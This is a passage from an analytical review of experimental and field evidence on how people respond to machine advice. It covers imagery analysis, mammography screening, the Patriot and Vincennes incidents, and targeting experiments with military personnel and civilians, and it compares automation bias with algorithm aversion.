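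None of these schedules would work for all of NGA's output. Reviewing two million detections a day at ten minutes each would take almost 42,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts, more than two and a half times the agency's staff. Even at 20 seconds each, it would take about 1,400. Most detections must therefore get a very short look or none, and somebody has to decide which ones to examine for longer.

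### Searching for rare targets

More review time would not solve every problem, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of displays did.

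The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 normal cases into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that about 1 percent of patients had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But if anything, the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed patients were waiting for results.

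Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people do not reliably get better or worse at telling them from other things, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. This shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

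The average may be too high for imagery work. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can indicate publication bias, and the effect was bigger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Imagery analysts seldom find out so quickly. The professionals in the analysis were radiologists and transport security officers, so the size of the effect in imagery analysts is uncertain. Still, the radiologists in the clinic missed 30 percent of cancers, even though they got no immediate correction when they passed one as normal.

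Software can help by changing what people search. In the launcher example, launchers make up 1 percent of all the vehicles but 31 percent of those in the queue, so rarity should be much less of a problem for the analyst who validates detections. It becomes a much greater problem for anyone who looks for launchers the software missed. That person has to find ten launchers among 9,712 unmarked vehicles, a base rate of 0.1 percent, and would need 54 hours even at 20 seconds per vehicle. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

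The opposite danger arises when almost every detection in the queue is real. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a study in which searchers raised more false alarms when 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target. A very high detection threshold might likewise make reviewers more likely to accept the few detections that are wrong.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that it was not eliminated by making people wait before they answered or by showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Planted targets worked better. Students searching for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a known T and pointed it out afterwards. The benefit depended on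 the planted targets resembling the real ones, so planted images of familiar launchers might do little to help analysts find a new model that looks different.

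## Why people accept wrong machine advice when reading images

The careful reviewer in the launcher example accepted 10 percent of the false detections, and the deferential one accepted 40 percent. Real reviewers can differ even more. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts labelled medical text using suggestions they could accept with one click. Most accepted 10 to 20 percent of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8 percent and another 58 percent. Their skill at the task did not reliably predict how many wrong text selections they kept.

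Something other than skill must therefore explain part of the difference. Psychologists have studied several causes, which often work together:

| Cause | How it could affect an analyst looking for launchers | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| A marked location attracts attention | The analyst studies the box and misses a launcher elsewhere in the image | Omission |
| A proposed label shapes what people see | The tank on a fuel truck starts to look like a missile tube | Commission |
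| Checking takes effort | The analyst accepts a doubtful label instead of opening last month's image | Commission |
| Long reliability lowers vigilance | After weeks of good detections, the analyst stops searching unmarked areas and skims the marked ones | Both |
| People share responsibility | Two reviewers each expect the other, or the software, to catch mistakes | Both |

### The cockpit experiment

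The founding experiment on automation bias, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a simulated flight task rather than imagery. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

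Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Yet students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong. A better average can therefore hide a small group of cases in which people do much worse than they would have alone.

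### Marked locations

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) brought the question closer to military imagery in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Sixteen people, half of them military, searched hilly terrain on the walls of a virtual-reality room for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed to about half of these targets and turned into an aiming mark once the target came into view. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, close to a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it, but the researchers made it stand out more than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority.

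The arrows helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. The procedure may have exaggerated this effect because each search ended as soon as the participant reported one object, so anyone who followed the arrow to a tank could not look further. An analyst can keep searching an image after checking a box, although a long queue gives them good reason to move on.

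Yeh (2000) later found, in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, that people noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a marked object when the marks were only partly reliable. Gardony, Okano and colleagues, who studied target-recognition displays for the US Army, also cite evidence that conspicuous marks pull attention strongly towards the marked target. The airport screeners made the same kind of omission error when they missed more knives in bags where a detector had marked a different part.

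A mark can also cause commission errors, because people who get to the marked place quickly may not look hard at what is there. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) gave 56 students augmented-reality headsets and asked them to find one object, built from coloured toy blocks, among 48 in a room. The students studied a picture of the object for five seconds before each search. Without help, they were right 65 percent of the time.

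Some searches came with an arrow meant to point to the object. For half of the students, the arrow pointed to a lookalike 17 percent of the time. In those searches, the real object was missing from the room, and the correct answer was to say so. Students were right 89 percent of the time when the arrow was right and 13 percent of the time when it was wrong.

In other searches, the headset kept the picture of the object in view but did not show where to look. Students searched more slowly than they did with no help, but their accuracy was 80 percent when the object was there and 43 percent when only the lookalike was, probably because they could compare the picture with what they saw. A detection box works more like the arrow, since it takes the analyst straight to one spot. Showing a reference image of a real launcher beside the box would provide some of the picture's benefit.

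### Suggested labels

People may accept a wrong label because they never check it, because they see contrary evidence and discount it, or because they look straight at the evidence without registering it. The last case is the hardest for an observer to detect because the person appears to have checked the label.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), a study of search drones, appears to include an example. In the study, 78 crowd workers and seven experts with one to five years of drone experience watched recorded missions. The screen showed video from the drones, with explanations of what they had detected and how they were responding. In one mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts believed that a person was there.

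Crowd workers who watched that mission correctly described only 23 percent of the situation, compared with 62.5 percent for a mission in which a drone correctly recognised mist. Yet 81 percent of those who saw the false person said they had looked at the drone's video or wanted to, so failing to look is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study can't establish their conclusion that explanations made automation bias worse, because every mission came with an explanation of some kind. Better support comes from older experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. After they saw the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation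 made students rely on the aid more, including when their trust was unwarranted. A single explanation on an analyst's screen could therefore both reduce algorithm aversion and increase automation bias.

Too much explanation can also make events harder to understand. When two drones reported events at once, 64 percent of crowd workers understood both events if the explanations were brief, compared with 48 percent if they were detailed. Only about a fifth said they had watched the video from both drones.

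A machine's agreement can also make people more confident without giving them new evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings of breast X-rays after seeing an AI's assessment. Some changed their classification because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is the purpose of a second reader. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. That trust was the main reason when trainees changed only their confidence. An analyst who upgrades a launcher from "possible" to "probable" because the software also identified it may be making the same mistake.

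### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting a detection usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean correcting the label, redrawing the box or writing a note. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how this kind of extra work affects reviewers. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark which figures were wrong, while others also had to find and type the right ones.

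Those who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also changed fewer figures that were already right, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68 percent against 66). The extra work made people less likely to object, whether or not the objection was justified. The two effects might cancel out for someone compiling a general record of vehicles, but not when accepting a false detection could lead to a strike and rejecting a true one means only another look the next day.

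Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, though the bonus was under a pound. People with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through, even after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with misspelled or invented digits and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. An imagery reviewer might likewise reject a shed labelled "launcher" but accept a decoy of the right shape, because recognising the decoy takes knowledge of how real launchers move and where their crews park them. A test that uses only obvious errors would greatly overstate that reviewer's ability to catch mistakes.

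### Trust built up over time

Reliable software gives people little reason to check it. If 99 of 100 detections are right, an analyst who checks them all will spend most of that time confirming correct detections and can prevent only one mistake. Warden and colleagues note that people can become more likely to miss an automation failure as the automation improves, though not all the research agrees.

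However, a short run of good or bad advice seems to have little effect on how people treat later advice. Whether the first three figures Beck and colleagues' participants saw were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, people who saw more badly selected text did not become more suspicious of wrong labels. Skitka's students put their aid's reliability at about 82 percent, when it was 94, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. So an analyst who claims not to really trust the model may not be checking it any more carefully.

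These experiments were too short to show how people respond to a machine that has been reliable for a long time. Skitka's simulated flights lasted just over an hour in total, but an analyst may use the same model on the same region for months.

### Shared responsibility

Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's follow-up experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second analyst might have another queue to review. Telling people to verify the aid's instructions made no difference either, but teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed.

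Sharing responsibility with the machine may matter as much as sharing it with a colleague. In the first experiment, students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). This doesn't prove that offloading caused the errors, since students who had relied on the aid might have described it that way afterwards.

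Beck and colleagues warn that when reviewers have all seen the same machine suggestions, their agreement may overstate the quality of their work.

### The evidence from breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening is the best-measured parallel to imagery analysis. Specialists search many images for something rare, faint and serious, and their judgments can be checked against later diagnoses. Studies of AI in screening appear to conflict. Wrong AI suggestions badly misled radiologists in one experiment, but AI support improved screening in a very large trial.

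In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale called BI-RADS. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
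|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each woman's risk, and only the highest-scoring mammograms went to two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant increase in false alarms. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, a difference that could be due to chance.

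Both results can be true because they measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while the trial measured how many cancers screening found across all its cases, most of which the software may well have handled correctly. Warden and colleagues' figures show both effects. Students given an arrow that was wrong 17 percent of the time were nearly always fooled when it was wrong, but their average accuracy still works out at about 76 percent, compared with 65 percent when they worked alone. If they had kept following the arrow just as readily, it would have lowered their average only once it was wrong more than about 32 percent of the time.

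In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment did not measure how much the correct ones helped.

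The Swedish software assessed mammograms and also determined which ones got a second reader, so part of the benefit may have come from directing people's time to the riskiest cases. Pairing a person with an AI doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that AI has matched human readers in breast screening but that recent studies cast doubt on whether the two reliably catch each other's errors.

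NGA could likewise find more launchers with Maven while its analysts accept some false ones they would have rejected on their own. An overall improvement would be good evidence for using the software to search, but weaker evidence that analysts can stop a particular mistake. Screening also has a later safeguard, because a suspicious mammogram leads to more tests before anyone operates.

### Whether expertise protects people

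Many automation-bias experiments use students or crowd workers, who have little reason to care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this may account for much of the bias. They reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work that matched their jobs. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

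This is a serious objection to applying the cockpit and toy-block results to professional analysts, but it isn't conclusive, because the studies also differed in difficulty, design and the quality of the AI. In Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists reading mammograms, even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports more encouraging results from a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. Some of the AI's false findings were harmless features that resemble an aneurysm, much as a fuel truck resembles a launcher. Of the scans on which the AI made false findings, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without AI but only 23 percent with it.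 For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so a modest effect on the most experienced group is still possible.

Experts can also give AI advice too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did. An imagery analyst who has spent twenty years studying one country's missile forces may need more persuasion to accept a correct detection than to reject a false one. The same analyst has less expertise to draw on after moving to an unfamiliar region in a crisis, when detections are also likely to pile up.

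Published studies that test these expectations on working imagery analysts are very hard to find, and none of the experiments described here used such analysts. The closest substitutes are studies of people with related training or tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public, and *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) studied 78 professional data annotators. Neither group has spent years learning what is normal at a particular missile base, as an imagery analyst might. Intelligence agencies may have tested their own analysts in secret, but the public case that expertise protects analysts from wrong machine advice depends mostly on evidence from radiologists.

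## How military personnel respond to machine advice

Unlike radiologists, who are in no danger from the images they read, a crew watching a radar screen in wartime may have seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack them. Two mistakes by American crews, in 1988 and 2003, are often cited as evidence of how people treat machine advice under that pressure, but they seem to support opposite conclusions.

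### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, a similar system for ships. Both systems can identify a radar track, assess whether it is a threat and fire without human input, or they can stop at an earlier step and wait for a person.

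Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the crews' training consisted of rote drills. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Yet in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm each engagement. In those cases, people who were formally in the loop made commission errors by confirming engagements of tracks that the system had misidentified.

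The incidents don't show that the operators had good reason to know better, or that the fault was mainly theirs. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures. It faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Patriot and Vincennes cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. An operator who follows the machine because that is the doctrine may not be biased. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than it deserves, the error lies with the senior officers responsible for those procedures. Teaching operators to be sceptical would do little to fix it.

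In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

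Accounts of the Vincennes incident disagree about whether Aegis worked correctly. An article from the Stanley Center states that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much, which would make the case another example of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues' account looks better supported because they cite an analysis of the incident that found Aegis had worked correctly. But even in their account, the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". The incident shows that correct data on a screen can fail to prevent a wrong shot, but it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because misreading a display under stress is different from weighing a machine's advice and rejecting it.

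Kahn and colleagues connect the Vincennes shootdown to a Navy culture that puts responsibility on the crew. Their evidence includes a training manual with a warning to sailors about faulty friend-or-foe equipment and an instruction to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't establish what the Vincennes crew had learned.

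Jon Lindsay, in an article from Georgia Tech (2026), argues that organizational factors explain the successes and failures of military decision-support systems better than the technology does. The Patriot and Aegis cases fit that argument, since the two systems were similar but failed in very different ways. But people study these cases because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how common either error is. Estimating that would also require counting the times when a Patriot crew stopped a bad engagement or an Aegis crew rightly believed the screen. In experiments, researchers can count both the errors and the correct decisions.

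### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly obscured aircraft.

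In most rounds, participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member after they had answered. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. In line with this, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could leave them more likely to follow bad advice than no introduction would.

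The top of the curve is less certain than a sample of 9,000 would suggest, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The measure of "background" also counted having heard about AI and having used products such as translation websites, so participants could score high without much technical understanding.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports on the same test, given in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

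| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice as high because they are based only on rounds in which the advice was wrong. They come from a statistical model of 870 such rounds from both groups. The 516 and 1,592 rounds seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. With 236 cadets doing five rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds, which is close to 516.

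A rough calculation gives almost the same rates as the model. If the advice was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they followed it in 20 of 258, or 7.8 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent for the public. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from counting only rounds with wrong advice, and very little from the model's adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The gap between the groups remains either way, although the cadets' adjusted rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

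The same check gives an odd result for the rejections. If half of the rounds had correct advice, the cadets "rejected" it 89 percent of the time. This is probably because the study defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it after seeing correct advice would count as averse to the algorithm. Cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice, so many of the 229 rejections may have been agreement. The paper concedes that its measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

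The definition also makes the rate of following wrong advice look low, because some people had already made the same mistake as the machine and had nothing to change. If participants did as well in the test as in practice, cadets would have switched about 10 percent of the time when wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, and the public about a third of the time. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

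West Point's training may not explain the difference between the two groups. The public scored only 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A gap remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people more familiar with AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered. The paper acknowledges that its results don't prove training made the difference.

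The cadets did respond to claims of testing, which members of the public of the same age mostly ignored. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Official approval, such as NGA's model accreditation, might similarly make trained users more willing to accept detections, including wrong ones.

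### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military experiment comes much closer to the choice of targets. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

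Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. He found no evidence of automation bias, but calls the work "a single study with clear limitations". Neither the abstract nor his essay gives the size of the effects, and a large sample can detect a difference too small to matter much in practice.

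A reader commenting below Schneier's post wrote that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each proposed strike, and that those who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A blog comment is a weak source, but if the second claim is right, reviewers' decisions may depend on their feelings about the enemy as well as about the machine.

The experiment compared two sources of information, not right and wrong recommendations. If reviewers approved 70 percent of strikes proposed by human officers and 60 percent of those proposed by software, they would be more reluctant to accept the software's proposals but could still be approving most of its wrong ones. Their reluctance would be justified if the software were less reliable than the officers.

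The effect of the explanations is just as hard to judge. According to the abstract, they promoted more thoughtful evaluations, which would be a gain. But closing the gap between human and machine sources shows only that people came to treat the two alike. Explanations can also increase unwarranted reliance on an aid, as they did in Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflage experiments. An explanation helps with targeting if it leads reviewers to approve more of the sound targets without approving more of the unsound ones.

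The University of Haifa's web page for the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the research as an experimental survey. Participants knew that researchers would study their simulated decisions, and no commander was waiting for a list of targets, so they may have been more cautious than they would be at work.

### Labels that trainee officers ignored

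In an Australian study, by contrast, the machine's advice seemed to have no effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long. The trainees played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in some clips and a gun or a phone in others, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

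Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-detection software. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, but neither kind made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision. The object the stranger was carrying often did affect their decisions. In one set of clips, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger had a camera, meaning they shot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels, which might have been expected to help prevent that mistake, produced no clear improvement overall.

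The experiment was small, and its margins of error were wide enough that it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led the trainees to disregard the labels, or that people prefer what they can see for themselves.

### Simulated drone strikes and random advice

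Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got the opposite result with civilians. They ran one experiment with 135 students and another with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture carried a symbol that meant either "enemy" or "civilian ally". One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence.

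A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing with the participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They had also explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

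| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct, all rounds | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice took away most of the students' advantage over guessing and left the online adults doing worse than chance. Some changes corrected mistakes, and people who had started with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than those who had started with the right one. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the online experiment, people changed their answers 67.9 percent of the time when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to military software, which usually has no face.

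Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been about 66 percent confident in it, on average, compared with about 50 percent for those who changed their answer. In both experiments, participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian."

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task is nothing like the way armed forces identify threats, and they call for tests on military personnel. Their results show how easily a machine can sway a person who is unsure, but not how often a trained officer would be that unsure.

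### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can isolate a single cause.

| Participants | Could they see the answer for themselves? | Did they answer before the advice? | Response to machine advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | Yes, in the easier rounds | Yes | Seldom followed it when it was wrong |
| Israeli personnel | Only through the information supplied | No | Less willing to approve its strikes than a human's |
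| Australian trainees | Yes, in the video | No, labels appeared in the video | No clear effect |
| Students and online adults | Only for a moment, then from memory | Yes | Usually gave in when it disagreed |

Access to the evidence probably explains much of the contrast between the cadets and Holbrook and colleagues' students. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and could work out the answer. The students had only a faint memory of a symbol that had vanished, while the machine seemed to have captured it clearly. Deferring to the machine was defensible, although they had no proof that it was accurate. An imagery analyst with the picture open is more like a cadet, but an officer approving a strike on a suspected fighter may be more like a student, because a photograph cannot show whether someone belongs to an armed group.

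Extra time helps only if people still have something to examine. The cadets had at most 10 seconds to judge each aircraft, but they needed to compare only three features. The students could think for as long as they liked after the pictures disappeared, and most of them still followed the machine's advice.

Answering before seeing an AI's recommendation makes people form their own view, which could plausibly protect them from overtrust, but it seems to do little good when the answer is close to a guess. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study had already answered and rated their confidence before the robot spoke. Holbrook and colleagues still suggest making people deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation, and cite a study of meal planning in which measures that forced people to think reduced overtrust.

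The timing of the advice also limits what the aircraft and drone experiments can show about military software. Analysts usually see the software's box and label from the start, so they give no earlier answer to compare with their final one. Experiments that count how often people change their answers after seeing advice would miss any influence on a first impression. The Australian experiment could have detected that influence because its labels were in the video, but its participants could see the stranger clearly and had been warned not to rely on the labels.

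A warning can't fully explain the Australian trainees' behaviour, because the students in Holbrook and colleagues' study heard much the same caution and mostly deferred to the robot anyway. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. They probably deferred because they had so little else to go on.

Higher stakes can make people more or less willing to accept a machine's advice, depending on who is in danger. The prospect of killing civilians made Israeli personnel more reluctant to accept the software's targets, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy. A Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may die, and the crew of the Vincennes also feared an attack. Someone reviewing a planned strike on a distant building is in no such danger, so they have less reason to approve it out of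 fear.

Like the cockpit experiment, these experiments did not reproduce months of working with software that is usually right. In the cadet and drone experiments, the advice was no better than chance, and no armed force would knowingly field such a system. A research review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The Patriot crews had ten years of apparent success behind them. Short experiments with poor advice may therefore underestimate how much a targeting staff would come to trust a good system.

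### Whether aversion is the larger problem

The military studies give serious reason to doubt the usual worry that reviewers will rubber-stamp a machine's advice. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars assume automation bias so often that the assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom. In his experiment, military personnel were reluctant to follow the machine's advice. The Australian trainees disregarded machine advice, and the cadets' rejections of correct advice outnumbered their acceptances of wrong advice 11 to 1. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that American troops' willingness to work with AI also depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations, although its survey measured attitudes, not behaviour.

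If this is right, armed forces may be training people to avoid the wrong mistake. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. Such training could backfire if it teaches only distrust. In Kahn and colleagues' version of the Vincennes incident, the crew would not have shot down the airliner if they had believed the machine.

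The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that military personnel automatically defer to a machine, but not to establish that aversion is the larger danger in targeting. The cadets' 11-to-1 ratio probably includes many people who agreed with the machine, and the Israeli results compare sources without showing how many wrong targets people approved.

Wrongly accepting a target is also usually worse than wrongly rejecting one, although an enemy who escapes can kill people later. Aversion is most dangerous when the machine's output is a reason not to shoot, as on the Vincennes. The Israeli experiment, as Shereshevsky describes it, tested how willing people were to approve strikes, so it offers little guidance on whether they would heed a machine's warning to hold fire.

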